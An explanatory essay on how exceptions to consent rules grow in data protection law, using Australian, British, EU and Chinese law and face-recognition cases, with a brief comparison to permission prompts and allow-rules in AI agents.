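# Exceptions to Consent: How They Grow in Data Protection Law and How to Limit Them in AI Agents

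## Consent rules and their exceptions

Many data protection laws contain a consent rule, which bars companies and public bodies from using information about a person unless that person has agreed. The same laws list exceptions that permit use without consent under stated conditions, such as a threat to safety or a company's legitimate interest. A long-standing worry is that these exceptions multiply, or are interpreted more broadly, until the rule covers very little. AI agents, which run commands, send email or pay for things on a user's behalf, raise a similar worry because developers build them to ask the user before certain actions and then add ways to skip asking.

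### A camera at a shop door

Suppose a hardware shop mounts a face-recognition camera over its entrance to spot people it has banned for theft or violence. Software converts each passing face into a biometric template, a numerical record of the face's distinctive features, and compares it with those of the banned customers. If nothing matches, the software deletes the new template within milliseconds. Whose agreement does the shop need under a consent rule?

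In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for retailers, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, counts a face as collected even if it is held only in a computer's working memory. The thousands of shoppers who match nobody therefore have the same claim to be asked for consent as the handful who match. A notice on the door is rarely enough, because the regulator expects consent to be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and given by someone with the capacity to understand it. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office similarly advises in *How do we process biometric data lawfully?* that an organisation must not assume that somebody who walks into a camera's field of view has consented.

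Consent can work where a business deals with its customers before it scans their faces. The ICO's example is a gym chain that replaces swipe cards with face recognition. Members agree to a clear written statement, and anyone who would rather not can type a PIN. A hardware shop that people walk into from the street can't ask them beforehand, so its owner has to look for an exception.

Australian law has two exceptions to consent that a shop could plausibly use to scan customers' faces. One applies where another law requires or authorises the scanning. The other applies in certain "permitted general situations", chiefly a serious threat to someone's safety or suspected unlawful activity, if the shop reasonably believes that scanning is necessary to deal with it. Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, relied on the second exception. It ran face recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021,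 according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, and scanned hundreds of thousands of customers, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against the company in November 2024. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal upheld parts of her ruling but found that the exception applied.

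The tribunal had records from Bunnings showing that staff in a store faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days. The stores were large, had several exits, and stocked axes and drills. Nobody disputed that asking every customer for consent was impracticable. The tribunal also reasoned that the cameras worked because they could scan nearly every face that came in, which no guard or ordinary camera could do. So scanning everybody, which gave the consent rule such a wide reach in this case, also helped satisfy the exception.

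Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* contrasts the decision with the regulator's older guidelines, which gave an outbreak of infectious disease as an example of a serious threat and advised seeking consent if time allowed. "Free-for-all" overstates the effect so far, because the OAIC still regards scanning every customer as disproportionate for less serious misconduct, and in 2025 the Commissioner refused the same exception to the retailer Kmart. Kmart had scanned everyone entering 28 stores over two years, mainly to catch refund fraud, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke's commentary *Facial recognition technology*. Kmart has challenged the Commissioner's decision, and the tribunal will hear the case in early 2027.

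A British shop would have to show that the scanning was necessary to prevent or detect crime, that asking for consent would defeat that purpose, and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. In both countries the shop first decides for itself whether the exception applies. Bunnings had stopped scanning about three years before the Commissioner ruled on it.

### Consent, and what lies outside the rule

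The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has the most widely known definition of consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear action. The gym offers a PIN because consent must be freely given, and a member without an alternative has no real choice. Consent is also specific to a purpose, so a new purpose calls for a new request. The person may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must be able to prove that the person consented.

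An exception removes the need for this agreement but leaves the rest of the law in force. Bunnings still had to tell shoppers about the cameras, keep the data secure and delete what it no longer needed. A scope exclusion puts an activity outside a law altogether, so neither the consent rule nor the conditions attached to its exceptions apply. The GDPR, for instance, excludes purely personal or household activity and the work of police and prosecutors against crime. If police ran the shop-door camera to look for suspects, a separate EU directive would govern them. The law scholar Kindt points out in *A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union* that this directive permits biometric identification where strictly necessary and with safeguards, whereas the GDPR prohibits it.

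Definitions can narrow consent rules much as exceptions do, but less noticeably. Under the GDPR, an image of a face becomes biometric data only after "specific technical processing", such as conversion into a template. A shop could therefore store years of ordinary security footage under the ordinary rules before anyone ran recognition software on it. Kindt objects that this leaves the riskiest stage, building the image collection, without special protection.

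A catch-all clause is an open-ended exception, such as "other circumstances provided by law", that later rules can fill. Australia's exception for collection that another law authorises works this way. South Australia now requires venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use face recognition to exclude barred gamblers, and it permits smaller venues to do the same. This required no change to the privacy statute. The OAIC limits the exception by reading it narrowly. The other law must explicitly refer to face recognition or directly entail it, and a general duty to keep barred gamblers out is not enough.

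### Where "exception" is the right word

For ordinary personal data, such as a name or a purchase history, the GDPR has no strict consent rule. Article 6 sets out six grounds on which a controller may use data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest, which applies when the controller's need outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, stresses in *Conditions for Valid Consent* that the regulation does not rank these grounds, and the ICO likewise calls none of them better than the rest. A company that relies on legitimate interest for ordinary records is therefore using one of the six grounds, not an exception to consent. People may reasonably dislike how seldom they are asked, but their complaint is about the design of Article 6 rather than an exception that has grown too broad.

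Article 9 is built differently. It prohibits the use of special categories of data, which include health data, political opinions and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, and then lists ten cases in which the prohibition does not apply. Ireland's regulator uses the word "exceptions" for them in the Data Protection Commission's *What is special category data?*. Explicit consent is itself the first of the ten. The others, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises, cover:

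- employment and social protection duties
- vital interests
- the activities of certain non-profit bodies
- data that the person has manifestly made public
- legal claims
- substantial public interest
- health or social care
- public health
- research, statistics and archives

Together, the ban and the consent clause amount to a consent rule, and the remaining nine clauses are exceptions to it. The shop with the camera needs one of these exceptions as well as an Article 6 ground. Kindt finds the list long and its terms vague, especially "substantial public interest".

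The clearest consent rule in EU law concerns devices rather than data as such. Article 5(3) of the *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, requires the user's consent to store information on their phone or computer or to read what is already there, which is why websites show cookie banners. The rule exempts access solely to transmit a communication and access strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

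### Verification and identification

Verification compares one face with one record, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. Identification searches for a face among many records, as the shop's camera does with every customer. Identification needs a database, which somebody can steal or put to new uses, and each extra comparison adds a chance of error. If a system wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons, checking 5,000 people a day against their own records would produce at most about one false match every twenty days. Checking the same people against a list of 500 banned customers would take 2.5 million comparisons and produce about 25 false matches a day.

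Biometric data is subject to stricter rules than passwords or addresses. Kindt takes the reasons from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Biometric data can contain information about health and race, it makes separate records easier to link, and people can't replace it after a leak as they can a password.

The GDPR does not clearly separate identification from verification. Its definition of biometric data covers processing that can "allow or confirm" identification, while the Article 9 ban mentions only "uniquely identifying", so lawyers can argue over whether the ban covers verification. The European Commission has proposed a new exception for verification where the data and the means of checking it stay under the person's sole control. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed it. Such an exception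 arguably strengthens protection by encouraging designs that need no central database, so the number of exceptions in a statute is a poor guide to how much protection remains.

### How an exception swallows a rule

Lawmakers can widen an exception by amending its text, as the EU may do with the ePrivacy rule. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position with a closed list of six purposes that need no consent, up from two in the current directive (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, sets out the conditions. The additions cover a site's own anonymous visitor counts, audience measurement by media services, technical security, and the measurement of advertising matched only to the page on display. Tracking people across websites would still require their consent. The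 position is not law, and the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own.

An exception can also grow without any change in its wording, when a larger share of actions relies on it. The wording of Australia's serious-threat clause is the same whether it covers one emergency or every customer of 62 stores. Detecting this kind of growth requires counting actions, because the number of clauses stays the same.

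Purpose drift is the use of data for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it. A shop might scan faces to keep out violent offenders and later search the same records for people who return too many goods. The GDPR requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes. Before using the data for another purpose, they must weigh how closely the two purposes are linked, what kind of data is involved and how the new use might affect the people concerned, unless consent or a law covers it. The regulation does not consider research and statistics incompatible with the original purpose if safeguards are in place. Purpose drift can leave a consent rule with little effect even when the exception's text stays short and few actions rely on it, because data lawfully collected once may be used many times.

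### Exception share

The share of actions that pass through exceptions can be written as a fraction:

exception share = E ÷ (E + C + N)

E is the number of actions allowed under exceptions, C the number taken with consent, and N the number taken with neither, which are breaches. The denominator is the number of actions the consent rule would cover if it had no exceptions. It excludes refused requests because no action followed.

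Suppose a shop scans 1,000 people in a day, 50 of them members who agreed in writing and the other 950 under a crime-prevention exception. The exception then covers 95% of the people scanned. If the manager counts only the four of those 950 whose faces matched the banned list, the share drops to 4 ÷ 54, or about 7%, although the shop scanned the same people. The OAIC's view that non-matching faces count as collected supports the 95% figure.

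A scope exclusion distorts the measure in a different way. If the police began doing 900 of those 950 scans, and the law excluded police work, the share would fall to 50 ÷ 100, or 50%, even though no more shoppers had consented. An honest audit has to report excluded actions alongside the share.

The figure also depends on which reading of the law is correct. Bunnings claimed the exception for every face it scanned, so its share was 100% on the tribunal's reading. On the Commissioner's reading, the same scans belonged under N and the share was zero. A high share therefore does not prove abuse, and a share may be low only because a regulator rejected the claimed exception.

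### Permission prompts

Before deleting a folder or sending a payment, an AI agent will often show the user a permission prompt asking them to approve that particular action. The prompt works as a consent rule, since the agent may not act unless the user agrees. The legal tests for consent apply fairly well. Approval is not informed if the user cannot tell what a command will do, and it is hardly specific if a single click covers forty different actions. The user can also withdraw permission, but as in law, withdrawal does not undo what has already been done, such as sending an email.

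Exceptions also have counterparts in AI agents, though the match is less exact. An allow-rule is a standing setting that lets an agent take a type of action without asking. It resembles broad consent given in advance if the user chose it, but is much closer to an exception if an employer or the software's maker set it.

Permission prompts differ most from GDPR consent in whose agreement counts. Under the GDPR, consent must come from the person the data is about, but a permission prompt goes to the person instructing the agent. When a sales manager tells an agent to upload a client list to a new service and approves the prompt, the clients haven't agreed to the upload. The ePrivacy rule is closer to a permission prompt, because it protects the user of a device whether or not the information on it is about that user. If someone runs an agent for purely private purposes, the household exclusion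 may take the whole activity outside the GDPR. The friends and relatives in that person's inbox then have neither a prompt nor the GDPR's protection against what the agent's user does.

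## Theories of why exceptions grow

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Exceptions* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991) that adding an exception to a rule is the same as changing the rule, even if the rest of the rule appears to stay intact. Whether a condition sits inside the rule or in a separate clause is often an accident of wording. For example, "no face scans without consent, except to stop theft" permits exactly what "no face scans without consent for any purpose but stopping theft" permits. Lawmakers who add an exception to a consent rule have therefore written a new rule, and in Schauer's view they should justify it by the purpose of the old one.

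Schauer thought a rule could have many exceptions if they were settled beforehand, but that it stops being a rule if the person applying it can add exceptions after weighing whatever seems relevant. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, objects that this account leaves no real exceptions, because each one becomes a change to the rule. A doctor who runs past an "authorized personnel" sign to treat a heart attack has not changed the rule. Finkelstein's account suits emergencies that no drafter listed, where the main check is whether the emergency was real. Data protection statutes mostly list their exceptions, and Schauer's account fits listed exceptions better.

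The philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that nobody can state all of a rule's exceptions in advance, a claim that Holton examines in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, replied that only certain rules in certain legal systems are open to new exceptions. If Schauer is right, drafters can choose whether a list of exceptions stays open. EU governments chose a closed list in October 2026, when they settled on six purposes for reading a user's device without consent, with no catch-all clause at the end.

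### Vague terms and catch-all clauses

An exception grows most simply when the party that benefits from a vague term also interprets it. For example, if a shopping centre is allowed to scan faces for "security", its manager might decide that security includes identifying people who park there without shopping.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, explains why terms such as "serious threat", "substantial public interest" and "necessary" are common. It distinguishes legal commands by when they get their content. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set off. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides what it requires only after somebody has driven. The three terms above are also standards. Standards take less work to write, but everyone subject to them has to work out what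 they mean, and so does the court in each case. Rules therefore save work overall when a situation comes up often. A single shop may scan thousands of faces a day, so Kaplow's reasoning favours an exception that names the offences it covers.

Kaplow was comparing costs and did not assume bad faith. Exceptions grow because the company using one decides what it means before a court does. A company that reads the term narrowly loses data at once, while one that reads it broadly faces consequences later, and only if somebody complains and wins. Most mistakes will therefore be readings that are too broad, and courts will see only the few that someone contests, often after the scanning has ended, as it had at Bunnings.

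A catch-all clause, like a vague term such as "security", leaves the content of an exception to be decided later, but through a further law or regulation. For example, a privacy act might permit scanning "in other circumstances provided by law", and five years later the transport ministry might issue a regulation allowing it in railway stations. The body that writes the later rule often runs the project that needs the data. Researchers can find the regulation because it has a date and a text, which a manager's private interpretation of "security" seldom has.

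### Thresholds, exclusions and renewals

Exceptions can also grow in several steps, each of which looks minor. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which a person may like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. A clear line between A and B does not prevent this if later voters, judges and legislators choose to cross it.

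Thresholds are easy to move in this way. Suppose a law requires consent for any face database of more than 1,000 people, and an amendment raises the figure to 10,000. Few voters would notice, and two more tenfold increases would exempt databases of up to a million people. Volokh attributes this inattention to a sensible use of limited time. People study the big proposals and leave small ones to politicians and organisations they generally trust, while reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. A committed minority can therefore win a series of small changes that it would have lost as a single proposal.

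The same effect can influence judges. Volokh argues that when a vague term allows a range of reasonable answers, colleagues and critics rarely object to a ruling close to earlier ones and are sceptical mainly of rulings far from them.

A scope exclusion can remove more protection in one step than a series of amendments. If a data protection law excludes national security and a ministry transfers an airport's face database to the intelligence service, passengers still walk past the same cameras, but nobody has to ask for their consent, inform them or delete their data under that law.

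Temporary measures can also grow through renewal. A city permits face recognition for a three-week sports tournament, then extends the permission to the summer festival, and to the one after that. Face recognition was the bold option before the tournament, but afterwards the council is choosing between renewing it and running it all year, which makes renewal the moderate course. Volokh cites an experiment that found a similar effect in how people choose between products. When the choice was between a cheap and a mid-range camera, half the subjects judged the mid-range one the better deal. With an expensive model added, the mid-range camera beat the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Volokh adds that people who think their legal system works reasonably well tend to take an existing law as evidence that what it allows is proper.

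Enough exceptions can change what people believe the rule to be. Volokh's example is the US requirement that police get a judge's warrant before a search. In 1991 Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it had become "so riddled with exceptions that it was basically unrecognizable". Volokh thinks people can remember the rule as "get a warrant unless there is a pressing need" if one reason explains every exception, but that if each exception has a different reason, they simplify the rule to "there isn't much of a warrant requirement". The GDPR's ban on using special categories of data is closer to the second case, since its exceptions range from membership bodies such as trade unions to historical archives. Volokh therefore supports a presumption against new exceptions, even small ones, which a strong reason can overcome.

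None of this shows that any particular exception will grow. Schauer warned in *Slippery Slopes* (1985), in a passage reprinted by the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, that many slippery-slope claims are "widely exaggerated". The blog gives the example of income tax, which governments could in theory set at 100% but have no reason to, because it would wreck their own economies. Volokh also admits that a first step can backfire by rousing opponents, and he used invented examples instead of case histories because it is so hard to prove that one step caused another. These mechanisms are best read as a list of things to look for, starting where somebody gains from the next step.

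### Purpose drift

A gym stores its members' face templates to open the door, and later searches the entry records for people who come less often and may be about to cancel. The gym has found a second use for data it already holds, without anyone widening an exception.

Scholars of surveillance call the wider phenomenon function creep. Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), found that hundreds of publications a year used the term and none had analysed it. Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system is properly for. The steps are too small to attract notice, but together they turn the system into something of a different kind, and people can reasonably dispute whether it should be doing the new job. By this definition, a gym that adds a second door has expanded its system without function creep.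 The cancellation search is a better candidate, because it uses a system meant for letting members in to study them.

Volokh's account of cost explains why the second use is tempting. Suppose a town votes on street cameras. One voter in five opposes them, another fifth would accept cameras but not face recognition or permanent archives, and the remaining 60% want the full system with both. In each of the last two groups, 30% vote no because of the expense. Plain cameras then win with 56% of the vote, whereas the full system would have received only 42%. A few years later, with the cameras paid for, someone proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost, and it passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but voters who opposed face recognition helped approve the cameras that made it affordable.

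Databases work like the installed cameras. Volokh quotes the law scholar Peter Swire, who noted that once an agency has paid to build a database, further uses may be worth their cost even if they would not have justified building it. The US government, for example, introduced Social Security numbers with an assurance that they would not become national identity numbers, then found them convenient for one purpose after another.

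An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes further than Koops. It treats the ability to take on new functions as a core feature of algorithmic systems, and function creep as their normal operation. That seems too sweeping for a door lock that keeps its template on the member's own card. It is a fair warning about central databases, though, and suggests setting limits when the data is collected, because each later use will seem to take little extra effort.

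### When the exception costs less than asking

An exception will grow if claiming it costs companies less than getting consent, even if the law, its interpretation and the technology all stay the same. For example, a company may write one internal memo claiming a research exception instead of asking a million customers for consent.

The comparison is simple to work through with invented figures. Asking costs €0.10 a person, or €100,000. If 30% refuse, and each person's data is worth €1 to the company, it loses another €300,000, so consent costs €400,000 in all. The exception costs €20,000 in paperwork, plus some chance of a €5 million fine. In symbols, where n is the number of people, c the cost of asking each one, r the share who refuse, v the value of one person's data, F the paperwork and L the fine:

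break-even chance of a fine = (n × (c + r × v) − F) ÷ L

In this example, a company that cares only about average cost will use the exception unless it thinks the chance of being fined is higher than (400,000 − 20,000) ÷ 5,000,000, or 7.6%.

Three-quarters of the cost of consent in this example comes from people saying no. Changing only the refusal rate gives:

| Share who refuse | Cost of consent | Break-even chance of a fine |
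|---|---|---|
| 0% | €100,000 | 1.6% |
| 5% | €150,000 | 2.6% |
| 30% | €400,000 | 7.6% |
| 60% | €700,000 | 13.6% |
| 90% | €1,000,000 | 19.6% |

The more people would refuse consent, the greater the risk of a fine a company will accept to avoid asking them. Suppose 30% would refuse. If the chance of a fine is 5%, the company uses the exception, though it would ask if everyone were sure to agree. If the chance is 1%, it would use the exception even if everyone would agree, because the expected fine is less than the expense of asking.

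The number of people also matters, because in this example the cost of consent rises with each person while the paperwork and the fine stay fixed. With 10 million people, the break-even chance of a fine is 79.6%. Above 12.55 million, the exception is cheaper even if the fine is certain. A fine has to grow with the number of people affected to deter large users as well as small ones.

Repeated use makes the exception cheaper still. For a project covering 40,000 people, consent would cost €16,000 and the paperwork for the exception €20,000, so a company new to the exception would ask for consent. A company that can adapt an old memo for €2,000 would use the exception unless it put the chance of a fine above 0.28%. Volokh describes the same learning effect in government, where practice with a limited programme makes a broader one look less risky.

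The model leaves out damage to a company's reputation and orders to delete the data, both of which make the exception more expensive. It also assumes that the exception is cheap to run. If the law required a separate judgement about each person, at €0.50 each, a million people would cost €500,000 and the company would be better off asking for consent. Companies therefore have reason to press for a blanket exception. The difficulty of administering an exception can also threaten its survival. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of obscenity, which US law excepts from the protection of free speech. The Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing that exception, partly because judges found the test hard to apply.

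### The case for a growing exception

All these explanations treat the growth of exceptions as a loss, which assumes that the consent rule was right to begin with. Daniel Solove, a privacy-law scholar at George Washington University, has argued for more than a decade that it often is not. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he argues that consent can make legitimate what would otherwise be wrong, but that in privacy law it is mostly a fiction. American companies post a notice and count customers who stay as having agreed. The GDPR requires a clear yes, but people give it under pressure, to thousands of organisations, about algorithms whose uses even experts cannot foresee. "Express consent cannot scale," Solove writes. Reading a thousand requests at five minutes each would take 83 hours, about two working weeks.

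Asking individuals for consent may also be the wrong approach. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argued that the harms and benefits of using data build up across many uses and many people, so nobody can judge them one request at a time. A customer who gives one shop her postcode and another her date of birth may see no harm in either, but a data broker who buys both can identify her.

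There is a serious defence of exceptions on the same ground as consent rules, that they protect the people concerned. A consent request leaves individuals to find the risks themselves, and their click then excuses the company. An exception with strict conditions makes the company show that the use is necessary and answer for it if it is not. The tribunal that reviewed Bunnings' records of threats asked harder questions than any shopper could have asked at the door. A broad consent rule also catches uses that hardly anyone minds, such as a hospital reading the record of an unconscious patient. Adding exceptions for those uses brings the rule closer to its purpose, which is Schauer's test of a good change, so the exception share would rise as the law improved.

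Solove (2013) calls the problem a dilemma because paternalistic rules deny people a choice even more directly than bad consent requests do, and he does not conclude that companies should decide for everyone. Elvy's *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), an invited reply to *Murky Consent*, also discusses the limits of consent but looks for ways to make it more meaningful. Fewer and clearer requests would address part of Solove's complaint without a new exception.

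The argument also casts more doubt on a yes than on a no. People who click "agree" to dismiss a pop-up may have agreed to nothing, though experiments are needed to tell how much thought they give it. Someone who hunts for the "refuse" button usually means it. Solove's work therefore gives good reason to doubt that the 70% who said yes in the cost example really consented, but much less reason to use the data of the 30% who refused.

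### Telling correction from erosion

The exception share rises whether growth is correcting a rule that was too broad or eroding a sound one, but other evidence can show which is happening.

The most direct evidence is what people say when asked clearly. An organisation that relies on an exception for a million people could ask a random thousand of them. At €0.10 each this would cost €100, and if 30% refused, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Paying each person €10 to read a full explanation first would answer much of Solove's objection and cost €10,000, half the price of the paperwork in the example. If 2% refused, the exception would mostly be sparing people a chore, but if 30% refused, it would be overriding the wishes of nearly a third of them.

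Refusals don't settle every case, since shoplifters would refuse to be scanned and it would be absurd to give them a veto. For safety exceptions, better evidence comes from comparing how often the exception is used with the danger that justifies it. Suppose a retail chain records 100 violent incidents one year and 120 the next, while its scans rise from one million to five million. Its use of the exception has grown much faster than the danger. The chain might still have a good reason, such as learning that most offenders avoided the scanners at the main entrance by using the side door, but it should have to produce records that show it.

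Where companies use the exception also helps show why they use it. If they are correcting a clumsy rule, they should use it mostly for data that people readily share, where asking wastes everyone's time. If they are escaping refusals, they should use it mostly where refusals are common, as the cost model predicts. Researchers could compare similar companies, some of which ask for consent and some of which claim the exception, and use the first group's refusal rates to estimate how many refusals the second group avoided. The two groups may differ in other ways, so comparing the same company before and after it switched would give stronger evidence.

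An exception should also be used less once the reason for it ends, as when an epidemic is over. If use stays level and the organisation offers a new reason, the exception has probably outgrown its purpose. A careful reviewer would still judge the new reason on its merits, because lawmakers sometimes discover in an emergency that the old rule was too strict. The reviewer would also consider who decided to keep the exception. A legislature that votes in public to keep it at least exposes its reasons to challenge, unlike a company that renews its own memo.

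The same exception can allow both uses that people would approve and uses that erode consent. A hospital might use a research clause for a study that nearly every patient would approve, and then use it to sell the same records to an insurer. A total count of uses under the clause would not distinguish the sale from the studies, so anyone testing for erosion has to count uses by purpose.

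## China: from consent alone to a list of exceptions

China began with a consent rule that had almost no exceptions and added them within a few years. Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, required "network operators" to obtain the consent of everyone whose data they gathered (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project). Article 42 let them pass data to others without consent only after making it impossible to identify anyone from it. A taxi app had to ask even before using the address a customer had typed in to order a car. Until 2021, companies had to rely on strict consent for everything they did with personal data, according to *Status of Consent for Processing Personal Data* (Paulger and Dorwart, 2022).

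### Eleven exceptions in a technical standard

The first list of exceptions came from a standards body. Its Personal Information Security Specification, a non-binding national standard that Tencent and Alibaba helped to draft, took effect in May 2018. Section 5.4 lists eleven situations in which an organisation does not need consent (DigiChina, *China's Personal Information Security Specification*). They include national security, public safety, criminal investigation, performance of a contract, news reporting, public-interest research by academic institutes, and keeping a product running safely. The eleventh is a catch-all for other situations specified by laws and regulations.

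JD Supra's *China Publishes National Standard*, a legal analysis from 2018, found some of these exceptions broader than their European counterparts, such as the one for fixing faults in a product. It also reports a policymaker's explanation that the standard left out the GDPR's legitimate interest ground because the Cybersecurity Law required consent and mentioned no exceptions, and the standard could not add what the law did not provide for. That reasoning would also have ruled out the eleven exceptions it did include.

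In principle a voluntary standard cannot relax a statute, but regulators judged companies by this one. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, used it when it told the payment service Alipay to correct its handling of data. A company that stayed within the eleven exceptions could reasonably expect the CAC not to act against it. The 2020 revision still had eleven exceptions, but it dropped the catch-all clause and added an exception for the organisation's own legal obligations.

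### The Civil Code and the PIPL

The Civil Code, in force from January 2021, gave exceptions a basis in statute. Article 1035 requires consent unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, while individual ministries issue lower-ranking rules. The legislature and the cabinet could therefore create exceptions to consent, but a ministry acting alone could not. Article 1036 excuses some uses from civil liability. Cheng (2020), in *On the Reasonable Use of Personal Information in China's Civil Code*, sorts them into three kinds: protecting the public interest, protecting the lawful interests of the person concerned, and reasonable handling of information that is already lawfully public.

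The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) followed in November 2021. Article 13, in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), names consent first and then six alternatives:

- a contract with the person, or staff management under lawful workplace rules and collective contracts
- statutory duties and obligations
- public health incidents, and emergencies that threaten life, health or property
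- news reporting and similar activities in the public interest, within a reasonable scope
- information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope
- "other circumstances provided in laws and administrative regulations"

The exceptions expanded during drafting. The first draft, of October 2020, had four alternatives to consent and the catch-all clause. The second added an exception for information that was already public, as Conventus Law (2021) reported, and the final text added one for staff management, according to the law firm Han Kun. Legislators put the staff management exception in the existing contract clause, so it did not lengthen the list.

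| Text | In force | Alternatives to consent | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017 | None | No |
| Specification, first edition | May 2018 | 11 | Yes |
| Specification, revised | October 2020 | 11 | No |
| Civil Code | January 2021 | Three kinds of excused use | "Unless otherwise provided" |
| PIPL | November 2021 | 6 | Yes |

The number of exceptions fell by almost half when they moved from the standard into the PIPL. Some of that drop was a real narrowing, since academic research and product maintenance no longer have their own clauses. National security and criminal investigation don't either, but an agency with a legal mandate in those fields can rely on the "statutory duties" exception instead.

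Lawyers disagree on whether the six grounds other than consent are exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021) treats all seven grounds as equal, like the six in Article 6 of the GDPR. Ning (2022), in *"Already Disclosed" Personal Information as a Lawful Ground*, reads Article 13 as a consent rule followed by exemptions. The wording supports Ning's reading. After the list, Article 13 requires handlers to obtain consent and then lifts that duty for items two to seven, whereas Article 6 of the GDPR has no such provision.

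According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the consent article of the Cybersecurity Law as amended in 2025 still requires operators to obtain consent and mentions no alternative. But a new paragraph in the preceding article requires them to comply with the Civil Code and the PIPL, which brings in the exceptions in both.

On its wording, the PIPL's catch-all clause admits only exceptions set out in laws and administrative regulations, which rules out lower-level rules. The State Council could still add exceptions without going back to the legislature. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2021) warned that ministries and local governments could use lower-level rules to get round the PIPL, and pointed to central bank plans to bring transport, phone and shopping data into credit records.

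### Why legislators left out legitimate interest

Shang (2020), in *Sharing Personal Information Beyond Private Rights*, urged China to borrow from Europe's legitimate interest clause. In 2021 the policy group CIPL recommended including such a clause in the next draft of China's data protection law, according to Hunton's *CIPL Submits Comments on China's Updated Draft Personal Information Protection Law*.

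Paulger and Dorwart suggest that regulators were uneasy about letting large technology companies decide, at least initially, whether their own purposes were reasonable. They also connect the emphasis on consent to public anger over scandals, one of which ended in the death of a high-school student whose data a company had sold. They are inferring this from outside the drafting process, but their explanation fits the list of exceptions. Outsiders can usually check whether an epidemic, a labour contract or a statutory duty exists, but it is much harder for them to check a company's claim that its interest outweighs a customer's.

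The clause for public information fits less well. Conventus Law described it as a limited form of legitimate interest, and Ning considers it too elastic. Ning would allow a use only if its purpose matches the reason the information became public. Under this test, if a clinic publishes a doctor's phone number so that patients can ring, a company could not use it to build a list for selling insurance.

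Without a general balancing clause, companies kept asking for consent. *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (2023) found that consent remained the most common ground for data use in mobile apps. This keeps the consent rule broad, but it also leaves people with the stream of requests that Solove considers meaningless.

### The safari park

China's best-known face-recognition case depended on consent alone. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, bought an annual pass to the Hangzhou Safari Park, which took his fingerprints and a photograph. Later that year the park told pass holders they would have to enter by face recognition, and Guo sued. The Diplomat's *China's Hyperactive Debates on Personal Data Protection* (2020) attributes the lawsuit to growing public concern, since it began before the government released a draft of the PIPL.

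Guo won in 2020 and again on appeal in 2021. The courts ordered the park to delete his data and pay him 1,038 yuan, roughly €130. According to the summary of the ruling in *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China* (Gong and Luo, 2025), the photograph had been for an annual card, and Guo had not validly consented to its use for face recognition because the park had never told him about that use. The court stopped this purpose drift by treating consent as specific to a purpose. But the courts declined to strike down the park's notices, so other visitors had to object for themselves.

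The Supreme People's Court issued rules for such lawsuits in mid-2021. Article 5 gives a defendant five defences:

- a public health incident or an emergency
- use in a public place to protect public security, in line with state rules
- reasonable news reporting in the public interest
- reasonable use within the consent that the person gave
- other circumstances provided by laws and administrative regulations

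The defendant has to prove the defense it relies on. Three months before the PIPL took effect, courts already had an open-ended list of defenses for using face recognition. The same rules also made it easier to refuse face recognition. If the manager of a housing compound makes it the only way in, courts must support a resident who asks for another way.

### Cameras in public places

Under PIPL Article 26, an operator may install cameras and identity-recognition equipment in public venues only as required to safeguard public security, and must follow state regulations and put up clear signs. It may use the images and identifying data for any other purpose only with each person's separate consent, meaning consent to that use alone. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025), concludes that an operator acting only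 for public security needs no consent.

In Australia, Bunnings had to show that asking shoppers for consent was impracticable. Article 26 has no such test, so a Chinese shop would instead have to argue that catching thieves counts as public security. If it does, the shop could scan everyone's face but could not use the scans to recognise big spenders.

The reuse limit is stricter than the GDPR's test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, because it permits only one purpose. Its weakness is that this purpose, public security, is broad. A railway station might install cameras to prevent crushes on the platforms, and police might later search the recordings for people wanted over minor offences. Both uses arguably serve public security, so Article 26 would not require consent for the second.

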